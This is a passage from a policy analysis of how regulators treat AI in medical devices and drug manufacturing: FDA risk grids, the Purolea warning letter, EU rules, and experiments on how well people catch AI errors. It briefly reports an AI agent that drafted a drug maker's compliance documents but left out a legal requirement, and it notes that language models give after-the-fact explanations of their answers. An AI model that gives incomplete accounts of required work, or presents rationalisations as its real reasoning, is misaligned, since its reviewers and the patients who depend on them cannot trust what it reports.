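The FDA has begun to consider the human role more directly for medical devices. Its August 2026 discussion paper covers devices with generative AI. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the agency as defining generative AI by its ability to produce synthetic content such as text, images and audio. Innolitics gives a fuller account in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), but it is a consultancy that prepares device submissions, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

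The paper rates each function of a device on two axes. One measures the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The other measures the activity, meaning how independently the function directs or takes action. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, another law firm's alert, gives the four positions on the activity axis:

- Informational and non-directive: the software provides information, such as a person's risk of a future cardiovascular event.
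- Informational and action-directing: the software tells the user what to do, for example by strongly recommending emergency care.
- Action-taking and supervised: the software acts under the supervision of a health professional.
- Action-taking and fully autonomous: the software acts by itself.

The FDA's examples, as Innolitics reports them, fall roughly into four groups:

| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
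|---|---|---|
| The software informs or advises | Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advising whether chest pain needs emergency care, or how to adjust a long-acting insulin dose |
| The software acts autonomously | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting the orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

The poison ivy advice is the least risky and the stroke orders are the riskiest. It is less obvious which of the other two groups is riskier. Software that prescribes antibiotics for strep throat acts without a doctor, but the infection is confirmed and the treatment is routine. Software that advises on chest pain takes no action itself, but the patient could die if it tells her to stay at home. The grid shows that risk rises along both axes, but not how much of one offsets how much of the other.

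The FDA is considering scaling the evidence to a device's place on the grid. Covington, a law firm, notes that the paper does not specify the scrutiny for each region, or how developers should match a function to the tests and monitoring it needs. It also finds the grid conceptually similar to the matrix for drugs. Companies face much the same problem with both, because they can work out which of their products is riskier but not what the regulator will require for each.

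The activity axis is harder to manipulate with wording than influence is. According to Innolitics, the FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive. The agency would also assess whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can end with an instruction to change a dose. Sending every patient to the emergency department would not count as safe, because the agency treats unnecessary escalation as a harm.

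The axis separates software that informs from software that acts, and supervised action from autonomous action, but it separates approval from supervision less clearly. In the accounts by Crowell & Moring and Innolitics, "supervised" could describe a doctor who must approve each prescription before it reaches the pharmacy, or one who watches prescriptions go out and can cancel them. If the doctor is called away, prescriptions keep going out only under the second arrangement.

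Draft reports are also hard to place on the axis. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two products in the FDA's Breakthrough Device programme, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, that write preliminary X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. Being in the programme does not authorise either product to be marketed. Such products would seem to belong on the informational half of the axis, because software that only writes a report takes no clinical action. But a radiologist can accept a complete draft without forming her own view, and her role is then closer to approving an action than to using a risk score.

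### Testing software as medicine tests doctors

A device that accepts any question can face more situations than its maker could test. The FDA is therefore considering a "competency-based approach" (Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026). The agency is reasoning from how examiners assess doctors. They test a doctor on a range of knowledge and skills, observe her in practice, and then trust her with cases that were not in the exam.

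For a device, the exam would be benchmarking, which means large numbers of tests outside patient care. According to Innolitics, the paper proposes ten elements, from which the FDA and the company would choose according to the device's intended use and risk:

| Element | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety-critical recognition | Whether the device notices an emergency in time, without raising needless alarms |
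| Staying in scope | Whether users can push it beyond its intended use, and whether it refuses too much |
| Calibration and deferral | Whether it is falsely confident about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge | Whether it follows current guidelines and knows contraindications and drug interactions |
| Information gathering | Whether it asks follow-up questions before settling on an explanation |
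| Quantitative analysis | Whether it calculates doses and converts units correctly, and notices implausible values |
| Communication | Whether users can understand it, and whether it encourages automation bias |
| Robustness | Whether answers hold up across repeated runs, rewording and long conversations |
| Subgroup performance | Whether it works across demographic groups, accents and levels of literacy |
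| Agentic competencies | Whether it plans safely, notices errors in its tools, and stops for a human check before irreversible actions |

The company would have to test the device as users will encounter it, rather than the foundation model it is built on. Whoever grades the answers, whether a person or a language model, should be independent of both the device maker and the foundation model's developer. Since benchmarks may not show how a device performs in real care, further testing in clinical settings would follow, though not always as a prospective trial.

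Only a few of the elements concern the people who work with the device. The communication tests cover automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. The agentic tests include stopping for a human check, and calibration includes deferring to a clinician. The rest would mostly measure the device by itself. This suits autonomous software better than it suits the X-ray drafting tools, because patients receive the report the radiologist signs, not the tool's draft. A tool with a slightly lower score could lead to better reports if its mistakes were easier for the radiologist to spot.

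In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because it thinks the word implies a general, human-like ability. It would rather have companies test the specific tasks a device performs, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when to call for help. The two approaches are closer than the objection suggests, since several of the ten elements are such tasks and each device would be tested only on the relevant ones. The Chamber is right, though, that a good overall score should not justify untested uses.

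### Disputes in the comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, with a wide variety of advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The comments may have some effect, because Rick Abramson, director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq.

The Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but doubts that companies and reviewers would place a given device at the same point on them. It considers the line between non-directive and action-directing information particularly unclear, and asks for objective criteria with worked examples from different areas of medicine. It also fears that if a small change of wording could move a device into a category with much heavier requirements, manufacturers would design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk. It would therefore prefer requirements that rise gradually.

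The request for examples is reasonable. Gradual requirements are harder to justify, because some differences on the activity axis are abrupt. A prescription either waits for a doctor or it does not, and a rule that treated this change as a small increase in autonomy would miss the point at which the software can proceed without one. The distinction between information and direction is better suited to gradual requirements, since advice can be more or less forceful.

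Tools for patients are more disputed. According to Innolitics, the FDA suggests that they may belong higher on the consequence axis because patients cannot check the output as a professional could. The Chamber opposes any presumption that these tools are riskier. It compares a tool that collects information for a later appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication, and argues that the rating should depend on how the output leads to action, including whether a qualified person reviews it first.

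The Chamber is right about its own example, because the patient sees a doctor at the appointment before being treated. But many patient-facing tools exist because no doctor is available, and the FDA's concern seems justified for those tools. A patient who asks about chest pain at night has nobody to check the answer and may have little time.

Both sides also include the human check on the consequence axis, which could count it twice. Suppose a doctor must approve a tool's recommendation. That requirement already moves the tool from autonomous to supervised on the activity axis. If it also lowers the consequence rating, the company receives two reductions for one doctor, even if she approves everything. The drug guidance avoids this by rating the consequence regardless of how the company uses the model. It mentions that some risk-management methods include detectability, the ability to notice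 a harm, as a separate factor. The question of whether a patient or doctor can catch an error would fit better there.

The FDA left open the question of legal authority, which is also in dispute. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* argues that the approach would require dramatic changes to the present system and "almost certainly" changes to the statute. In January 2025, before the discussion paper appeared, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that the device makers' association AdvaMed thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways for the new technology.

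How easily the grid fits into present law depends on what the FDA uses it for. US law already sorts devices into Class I, II and III by risk, and Covington finds it unclear how the grid would relate to those classes. The Chamber accepts the grid as a guide to risk management and evidence but does not want it to determine a device's class or its route to market, which the statute governs. Using the grid only to decide how thoroughly a company should test would be close to what the FDA does now. A separate licensing system for software, modelled on the one for doctors, would be much harder to fit into the law.

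### Influence and activity compared

The same arrangement can rate very differently on influence and activity. The FDA has rated influence only for Drug A as proposed and for Drug B's fill check, and it designed the activity axis for devices, so the other ratings here are by analogy.

| Arrangement | Model influence | Activity | Level of human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A toxicologist decides from synthetic data alone | High | Informational | Assistive |
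| The Drug A model alone decides who goes home | High | Fully autonomous | Autonomous |
| A doctor signs each Drug A discharge but sees only the prediction | High by definition, though a sponsor could claim less | Supervised | Approval |
| A doctor examines each Drug A participant and then decides on discharge | Lower | Informational | Assistive |
| Staff release a Drug B batch after measuring a sample | Low | Informational | Assistive |
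| Software releases a Drug B batch when cameras and an automatic scale agree | Low | Fully autonomous | Autonomous |

Activity tracks the level of human involvement more closely than influence does. It distinguishes the two ways of releasing Drug B, which have the same influence rating, and would alert a regulator that nobody is following individual batches. Activity is also easier to verify, because an inspector can see whether a batch leaves the factory without a person deciding to release it.

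Influence is a better measure than activity for detecting when a human decision depends on a model. The toxicologist with synthetic data rates the same on the activity axis as any other scientist reading a report. Only influence shows that she has nothing to compare the report with, so if the model is wrong, she will probably be wrong too. This dependence is the more common danger in drug submissions, because a person nearly always makes the final decision, so the FDA had good reason to choose influence there.

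A regulator would learn more from measuring both a model's influence and its autonomy than from measuring either alone. The regulator needs strong evidence about the model when its influence is high, whoever makes the decision, and evidence about what happens when it fails with nobody watching if its autonomy is high. Neither measure distinguishes a doctor who reads every chart from one who signs without looking, if both have the same information and the same power to refuse. A sponsor that wants credit for a doctor's review should therefore have to run the same cases with and without the doctor and count the errors the doctor corrects and introduces.

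## What human review must do and how well it works

US drug law required people to approve specifications and check records long before companies had AI to write them. The rules specify who must do the checking, but a reviewer can satisfy them while missing most of the software's errors. In some experiments, doctors checking AI advice missed more errors than they caught.

### The Purolea warning letter

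In April 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The letter appears to be the agency's first to explicitly address AI in drug manufacturing, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers* (cGMP stands for current good manufacturing practice).

Many of the problems described in the FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) had little to do with AI. Investigators found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes. The labels of two products offered relief from shingles and genital herpes, although the FDA had approved neither. The company's quality unit, the staff who must approve or reject a drug maker's products and procedures, had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release.

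The owner also told investigators that the company used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its product specifications, procedures and master production records. When investigators pointed out that the company had never validated its manufacturing process (shown that it reliably gives a product of the right quality), she replied that she had not known the law required this, as the AI agent had never told her.

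The FDA did not object to Purolea drafting documents with AI, but said the company had to check that they were accurate and complied with the rules. Purolea's failure to do so violated 21 CFR 211.22(c), a regulation on the quality unit's duties. The company had already stopped making drugs. The agency wrote that if it starts again with AI's help, "any output or recommendations from an AI agent must be reviewed and cleared" by an authorised member of the quality unit.

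The owner could have read and signed every page the AI wrote and still have sold drugs from an unvalidated process, because a reviewer notices that a requirement is missing only if she knows about it. She therefore needs expertise as well as the authority to sign. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes a later statement by Michael Davis, the acting director of the FDA's drug centre, that the reviewer must be an "expert" and must clear the output before anyone acts on it.

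James Boiani, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, told BioSpace that he considered the letter a traditional enforcement action in which AI was heavily involved. That seems right, because a company that had copied its specifications from a website without checking them would have broken the same rule.

### Whether every output needs a person

Taken literally, the demand to clear "any output" would put all AI in drug manufacturing at the approval level. The cameras that inspect Drug B produce a verdict on every vial, so someone from the quality unit would have to clear 10,000 verdicts for a batch of 10,000.

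The regulation the FDA cited is narrower. *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires the quality unit to approve or reject all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. This duty applies whether a person or a chatbot wrote the specification. *§ 211.192 Production record review* also requires the unit to review and approve all production and control records. Neither regulation requires it to approve each intermediate result that a computer produces.

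The eCFR's *§ 211.68 Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment* has a more flexible rule for computer output. Companies must check the output for accuracy, but how much and how often they check depends on the system's complexity and reliability. The regulation also lets automated equipment replace one of the two people who would otherwise perform and check certain steps, such as weighing ingredients, if one person checks that the equipment worked properly.

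Manufacturers once asked the FDA to drop routine checks for computer systems they had already validated. In *CPG Sec. 425.400 Computerized Drug Processing; Input/Output Checking* (1982, reissued 1987), the agency explained that it refused because errors had occurred even in validated systems and insufficient checks had led to several recalls. But it accepted that companies need not check all input and output, and that good built-in controls could reduce manual checking.

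One way to reconcile the old rules with the new letter is to distinguish documents that govern production from data that production generates. A person should approve every AI-written specification, because a missed error affects every batch made under it. When a camera inspects vials, the company can check only a share of its verdicts, based on how reliable the camera has proved, because each mistake affects one vial. The FDA has not adopted this distinction for AI. The letter concerns one company with a very poor record, but Davis spoke about drug makers in general.

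Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, writing in the National Law Review, say that how much review is needed remains an open question. They argue that a standard that let companies review less as a tool proved more reliable might encourage better tools. Without one, quality staff who may have to answer for violations have good reason to check everything. At a conference four months before the letter, experts had already asked the FDA to clarify its approach to AI used in making products (Eglovitch, 2025, *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity*). Vernessa Pollard of the law firm DLA Piper told BioSpace that she expected guidance on AI in manufacturing within one to two years.

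Mondaq's (2026) legal commentary on the letter advises companies to define who must sign off AI output and to keep audit trails showing that reviewers find and fix gaps. Such a trail is much better evidence than a signature, but it doesn't show on its own how many errors the reviewer missed. A trail with 40 corrections could mean that the reviewer caught 40 of 50 errors or 40 of 400.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

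Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, providers of AI systems classed as high-risk must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must enable these people to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias.

Article 14 requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". This ties oversight to the human role more directly than the FDA's drug guidance does, but it doesn't specify which kind of oversight each level of autonomy requires. Certain biometric identification systems are the only ones whose results people must confirm before anyone acts on them, and two people must usually do so. For other systems, a provider could argue for supervision instead of approval.

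*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people trust accurate systems more and so become worse at noticing when they fail. It says Article 14 neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses such problems. It is unfair to say that Article 14 doesn't acknowledge them, since it mentions automation bias by name. The criticism that it doesn't seriously address them is stronger, because Article 14 requires only that people can remain aware of the bias, and a reviewer who is aware of it can still miss errors because of it.

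The duty applies to only some products in regulatory science. According to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, AI inside a product on the Act's main list is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. The list includes medical devices and diagnostics. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025) also covers AI systems that are themselves devices. It counts those in classes IIa, IIb and III as high-risk, but not the simplest class I devices or those that a hospital makes for its own use.

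Medicines, foods and industrial chemicals are not on the list, so a tool that drafts specifications for a drug factory would not be high-risk merely because it helps to make a medicine. Drug A's model might be high-risk if EU law treated software that determines who stays in hospital as a medical device.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 also gave companies more time to comply with the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

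Device makers may never have to comply with Article 14 in its present form. *Artificial intelligence*, a statement from Team-NB, the association of bodies that assess devices, says the Act's requirements still apply to devices directly. But a new provision (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows limits on several requirements, including Article 14, where product law protects people equally well. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). It still makes sense for device makers to design for oversight, since any equivalent rule would have to protect patients equally well.

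### The draft Annex 22

The closest European counterpart for drug factories is the planned Annex 22 on AI. The European Commission published a draft in July 2025 and took comments until October. The final version is not due until early 2027, so the wording may change.

For critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft accepts only models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input. It says that companies should not use generative AI for critical work, and that for other work qualified staff should make sure its output is suitable. An inspector who judged that writing a drug's specifications is critical could therefore object to Purolea's use of AI even if an expert had checked every page, whereas the FDA would allow it after such a review.

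The draft also lets a company test a model less when a person makes the final decision. In return, the company should monitor that person's performance as it would for any other manual process, and may have to review every output. This is better than simply requiring a reviewer, because it recognizes that reviewers can perform well or badly. But the draft gives no way to measure how good a reviewer is, so a company could test its model less without knowing whether the reviewer makes up for it.

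### Errors that review removes and adds

A reviewer can correct the software's mistakes, but can also change a right answer to a wrong one. Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The error rate after review is then:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

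The table applies this to 10,000 cases. The rates are invented for illustration, with *f* at 0.5 per cent throughout.

| AI error rate | Catch rate | Errors before review | Errors missed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 200 | 40 | 49 | 89 |
| 2% | 30% | 200 | 140 | 49 | 189 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 50 | 35 | about 50 | about 85 |

A good reviewer more than halves the errors of the weaker software, while a poor one barely reduces them and increases the errors of the better software. To remove as many errors as she introduces, a reviewer has to catch about 25 per cent of the AI's errors when its error rate is 2 per cent, and 99.5 per cent when its error rate is 0.5 per cent. A reviewer who was useful when a company bought its software could therefore become harmful after an upgrade, even though she worked the same way as before.

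The formula treats all errors as equally serious, but they rarely are. In the Drug A trial, keeping a safe participant overnight is a much smaller mistake than sending home someone who then has a severe reaction. In the table's last row, the reviewer corrects 15 errors and adds about 50. Her review is still worthwhile if each error she corrects is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as each one she adds. A company that relies on this argument should have to explain how it compared the harms.

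The catch rate may also fall as the software improves, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Reading a toxicology summary is a different task, but if reviewers behave similarly, a company can't assume that a catch rate measured on an early, error-prone version of the software still holds for a better one.

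At the supervised level, people often check a sample of cases instead of all of them. If a checker reviews 299 randomly drawn cases and finds no errors, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent, because at a rate of 1 per cent the chance of finding no errors is 0.99^299, or just under 5 per cent. If the sample contains one error, the company needs 473 cases for the same confidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 0.1 per cent, it needs 2,995 cases without an error.

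Good software will often fail this test. With a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, it has only about a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises every error. If she catches only 30 per cent of them, 299 apparently correct cases show only that the error rate is below about 3.3 per cent. Sampling therefore needs a more careful check of each case than full review does, but of far fewer cases.

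### Experiments with people who check AI

The 30 per cent catch rate in the table is not especially pessimistic. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious each looked. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave them reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

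When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 20 per cent of the time, moderately experienced ones 25 per cent and very experienced ones 46 per cent. When it was right, all three groups gave the right rating about 80 per cent of the time, so they rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions. If 30 per cent of suggestions were wrong, the formula with these figures would give about 38 errors per 100 cases for the inexperienced radiologists and about 29 for the very experienced ones, compared with 30 for accepting every suggestion.

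That comparison is a bit harsh on the radiologists, because doctors often disagree about neighbouring points on the scale. An AI system that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases would also be unusually poor. Experience still had a striking effect, which suggests that companies will get much less from checking if they give it to their most junior staff.

Training in AI does not seem to solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, more than most reviewers will get. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for doctors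 given error-free advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how the doctors would have scored alone.

Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave half of a group of 50 doctors access to GPT-4, then a leading language model, for a set of difficult cases. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so it also outscored the doctors who used it.

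*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, combining 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Both sellers of AI tools and critics of human review can therefore cite the study accurately.

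Adding AI tended to help where people alone were more accurate than the AI, but where the AI was more accurate, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. A reviewer has to judge when to overrule the software, and someone who is worse at the task will often judge this wrongly.

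The studies in that analysis date from 2020 to 2023. AI systems have become much more capable since then, so adding a person probably now makes the result less accurate on more tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people created something, such as a text, than when they chose between options. That is mildly encouraging for regulatory writing, although only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

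A reviewer's skill may also decline. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In 1,443 examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres adopted it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the drop. If the loss of skill is real, a company that measures its reviewers only when it introduces a system will overestimate how well they perform later.

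None of these researchers were studying regulatory work. A radiologist has seconds or minutes for an image, while an assessor at a medicines agency may have weeks for an application and colleagues who read the same file. The assessor could therefore do considerably better, but this needs to be measured, because the assessor also has far more material in which to miss an error.

### A study of AI-assisted regulatory writing

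One study did use a regulatory task. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025) tested AutoIND, a tool that drafts parts of the application a US company files before first giving a new drug to people. They had the tool write new summaries of the laboratory and animal studies for two applications that the FDA had already cleared. The authors work for Takeda, the drug company that filed the applications, and Weave, the company that makes the tool.

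For the first application, the tool produced a draft from 61 study reports (18,870 pages) in 3.7 hours. For the second, it took 2.6 hours to produce one from 58 reports (11,425 pages). Experienced writers estimated that each draft would have taken about 100 hours by hand, which implies a time saving of about 97 per cent. That figure relies on the writers' estimate from memory and excludes the time people would need to correct the draft.

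An experienced regulatory writer then scored the drafts, which received 70 and 78 per cent of the possible points overall. Each part scored above 89 per cent for correctness. But the toxicology summaries, which matter most for safety, scored only 32 and 59 per cent for completeness, and 7 and 37 per cent for giving the important findings enough emphasis. Eser and colleagues conclude that 10 to 25 per cent of the content needed revision, but the scores don't support that, because a draft can lose most of its points for emphasis for underplaying a single finding.

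They also report that the drafts had no critical regulatory errors, which is hard to reconcile with their definition. Before the study, they had defined such an error as a misstatement or omission likely to change how a regulator interprets safety, efficacy or compliance. One of their two examples was leaving out a mandatory analysis of the doses the animals received, and the tool left out that analysis every time. It also reported an increase where the source showed a decrease, and relationships between dose and effect that did not exist.

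The study measured the errors a reviewer would have to catch, but didn't test how many would remain after review. The tool also used GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have long overtaken, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current software. The kinds of error are more informative. A reviewer can find a wrong number by comparing it with the source, but can notice a missing analysis only by knowing what should be there, as with Purolea's missing validation.

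The time estimate also suggests that writers may check little against the sources. A writer who spent 100 hours only reading would have about 19 seconds for each of 18,870 pages. Experienced writers must already choose which pages to read closely. An AI draft could help them choose better, or steer them away from material the tool overlooked.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that evidence like this undermines most oversight rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or recommend human checks on government algorithms. He found that these policies rely on people to do things that research suggests people can't do reliably, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong and knowing when to overrule it.

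More seriously, Green argues that such rules can make matters worse. An agency can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable by pointing to the person who checks it, without fixing the algorithm. The check also distracts from whether the agency should use the algorithm at all, and the reviewer may take the blame when the algorithm fails. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan.

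Green wrote about government agencies, which have often adopted algorithms with little testing in areas such as criminal justice and welfare. Drug and device makers already have to validate much of what they use, so human review usually adds to other evidence. But his argument still applies to two of the texts discussed here. The draft Annex 22 lets a company test a model less because a person makes the decision, and the FDA's drug guidance could let a sponsor claim a lower model influence for the same reason. Under both, a company can offer human review in place of evidence about the software before anyone has evidence of how well the reviewer performs.

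It doesn't follow that companies should remove the reviewer. Without one, Purolea's AI-written specifications would have had no check. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that human control is meaningful only if people understand how a system reaches its decisions and can intervene effectively. This standard is useful, but a company still has to show that its own reviewers meet it, and there are several ways to do that or to make it more likely that they will.

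**Testing the pair.** A company can measure *c* and *f* by running the same cases with and without the reviewer, as Drug A's sponsor could do with its doctor. This is the most direct way to provide the evidence Green demands, but it requires many cases. To estimate a catch rate to within about 10 percentage points, a company needs roughly 100 AI errors, and software that is wrong 0.5 per cent of the time makes that many in about 20,000 cases.

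**Seeded errors.** The company can plant known mistakes instead of waiting for real ones. Airports do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and afterwards notifies the screener that the threat was fictional. Planting errors also makes mistakes more common, which may help reviewers stay alert. The planted errors must resemble the AI's real ones, which in regulatory writing means deleting required analyses as well as changing numbers. The company must also remove every planted error before a document becomes an official record, so seeding copies is safer.

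**Workload limits.** US laboratory rules limit a technician who screens cell samples for cancer under a microscope to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. At that limit, the technician has an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. Laboratories must also re-examine at least 10 per cent of negative cervical smears. The FDA's letter and Article 14 contain no similar rules for people who review AI output. A single limit would not suit both a one-page procedure and a toxicology summary, but a company could set its own limits at the workload where reviewers start to catch a smaller share of errors.

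**Independent first judgement.** A reviewer can record her own answer before seeing the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accept advice, in an online experiment with 199 participants. Together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the AI's answer did, but participants liked them less. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with advice from an AI. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first may therefore raise both *c* and *f* in the formula, so it suits work in which a missed error is much more harmful than a needless change.

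Answering first also takes time, because the reviewer does the work the AI was supposed to save. For a long document, a partial version may be enough. Before opening an AI-written toxicology summary, a toxicologist could look through the main study reports and list the findings and analyses the summary must contain. She would then notice if the draft left out the dose analysis, without writing the summary herself.

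## What explanation each level needs

A company can also give its reviewers an explanation of each AI output, hoping they will catch wrong answers by noticing bad reasons. Official texts often call for explanations but use the word to mean several things, and an explanation that helps an inspector can be useless to the person approving a case.

### Reasons, descriptions and records

Suppose the Drug A model rates a trial participant as low-risk and she then has a severe reaction at home. Her doctor would want a reason for that rating, and so would she, in words she could follow. An FDA reviewer would want a description of how the sponsor built the model and how it performed in tests. An auditor would want a record of which laboratory values went into the model that day, which version was running, what it returned and whether anyone looked at the result.

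A sponsor can have any of these without the others. A neural network tested on thousands of patients may come with an excellent description but no usable reason for any individual rating. A complete log records that the model returned "low risk" at 9.14 a.m., but not the reason for that rating.

Some models, such as a score that adds two points for a raised liver enzyme, are simple enough for a person to trace from input to output. The EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) calls this interpretability. It uses "explainability" more loosely, for a system's ability to provide explanations, which are often indirect.

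For larger models, the reason usually comes from a second calculation. A method called LIME makes small changes to the inputs and fits a simple model to the way the prediction moves. Another, SHAP, measures how much the prediction changes as each input is added, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. The results sum to the prediction:

prediction = average prediction + sum of the inputs' contributions

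If the average predicted risk is 5 per cent, a participant's normal liver enzymes might contribute −2 points, her age −1.5 and her smoking +0.5, which gives 2 per cent. A doctor who knew that the enzyme result came from a mislabelled sample could reject the rating at once. But if the participant takes a medicine that makes the reaction more likely and the sponsor never gave the model that information, the explanation won't list the medicine, and the doctor will have to think of it herself.

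### Whether reasons expose errors

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Advice from a standard model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when a heat map showed which parts of the X-ray the advice was based on. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The heat maps barely helped, even though they highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, which was a clue that the model was biased.

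A more specific reason can be more persuasive without being more useful. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) gave 220 doctors, most of them radiologists, chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. Each explanation either marked the suspicious area on the image or showed similar past cases. When the advice was right, doctors were right 92.8 per cent of the time with the marked area and 85.3 per cent with past cases. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 per cent. The study didn't test advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether either kind was better than none.

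Text explanations have a similar problem. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with a language model's help. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

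The result about sources fits an older finding. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with AI advice. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. A link to the page of a study report makes checking much easier, at least for a claim about what the report contains. A heat map doesn't do this for pneumonia, because a radiologist still has to decide what the marked area shows.

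### A language model's account of its own answer

A language model's fluent explanation of its answer is easy to mistake for a record of how the model reached that answer. Bassan, Amberg and colleagues (2026) warn in *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* that such explanations are often after-the-fact rationalisations.

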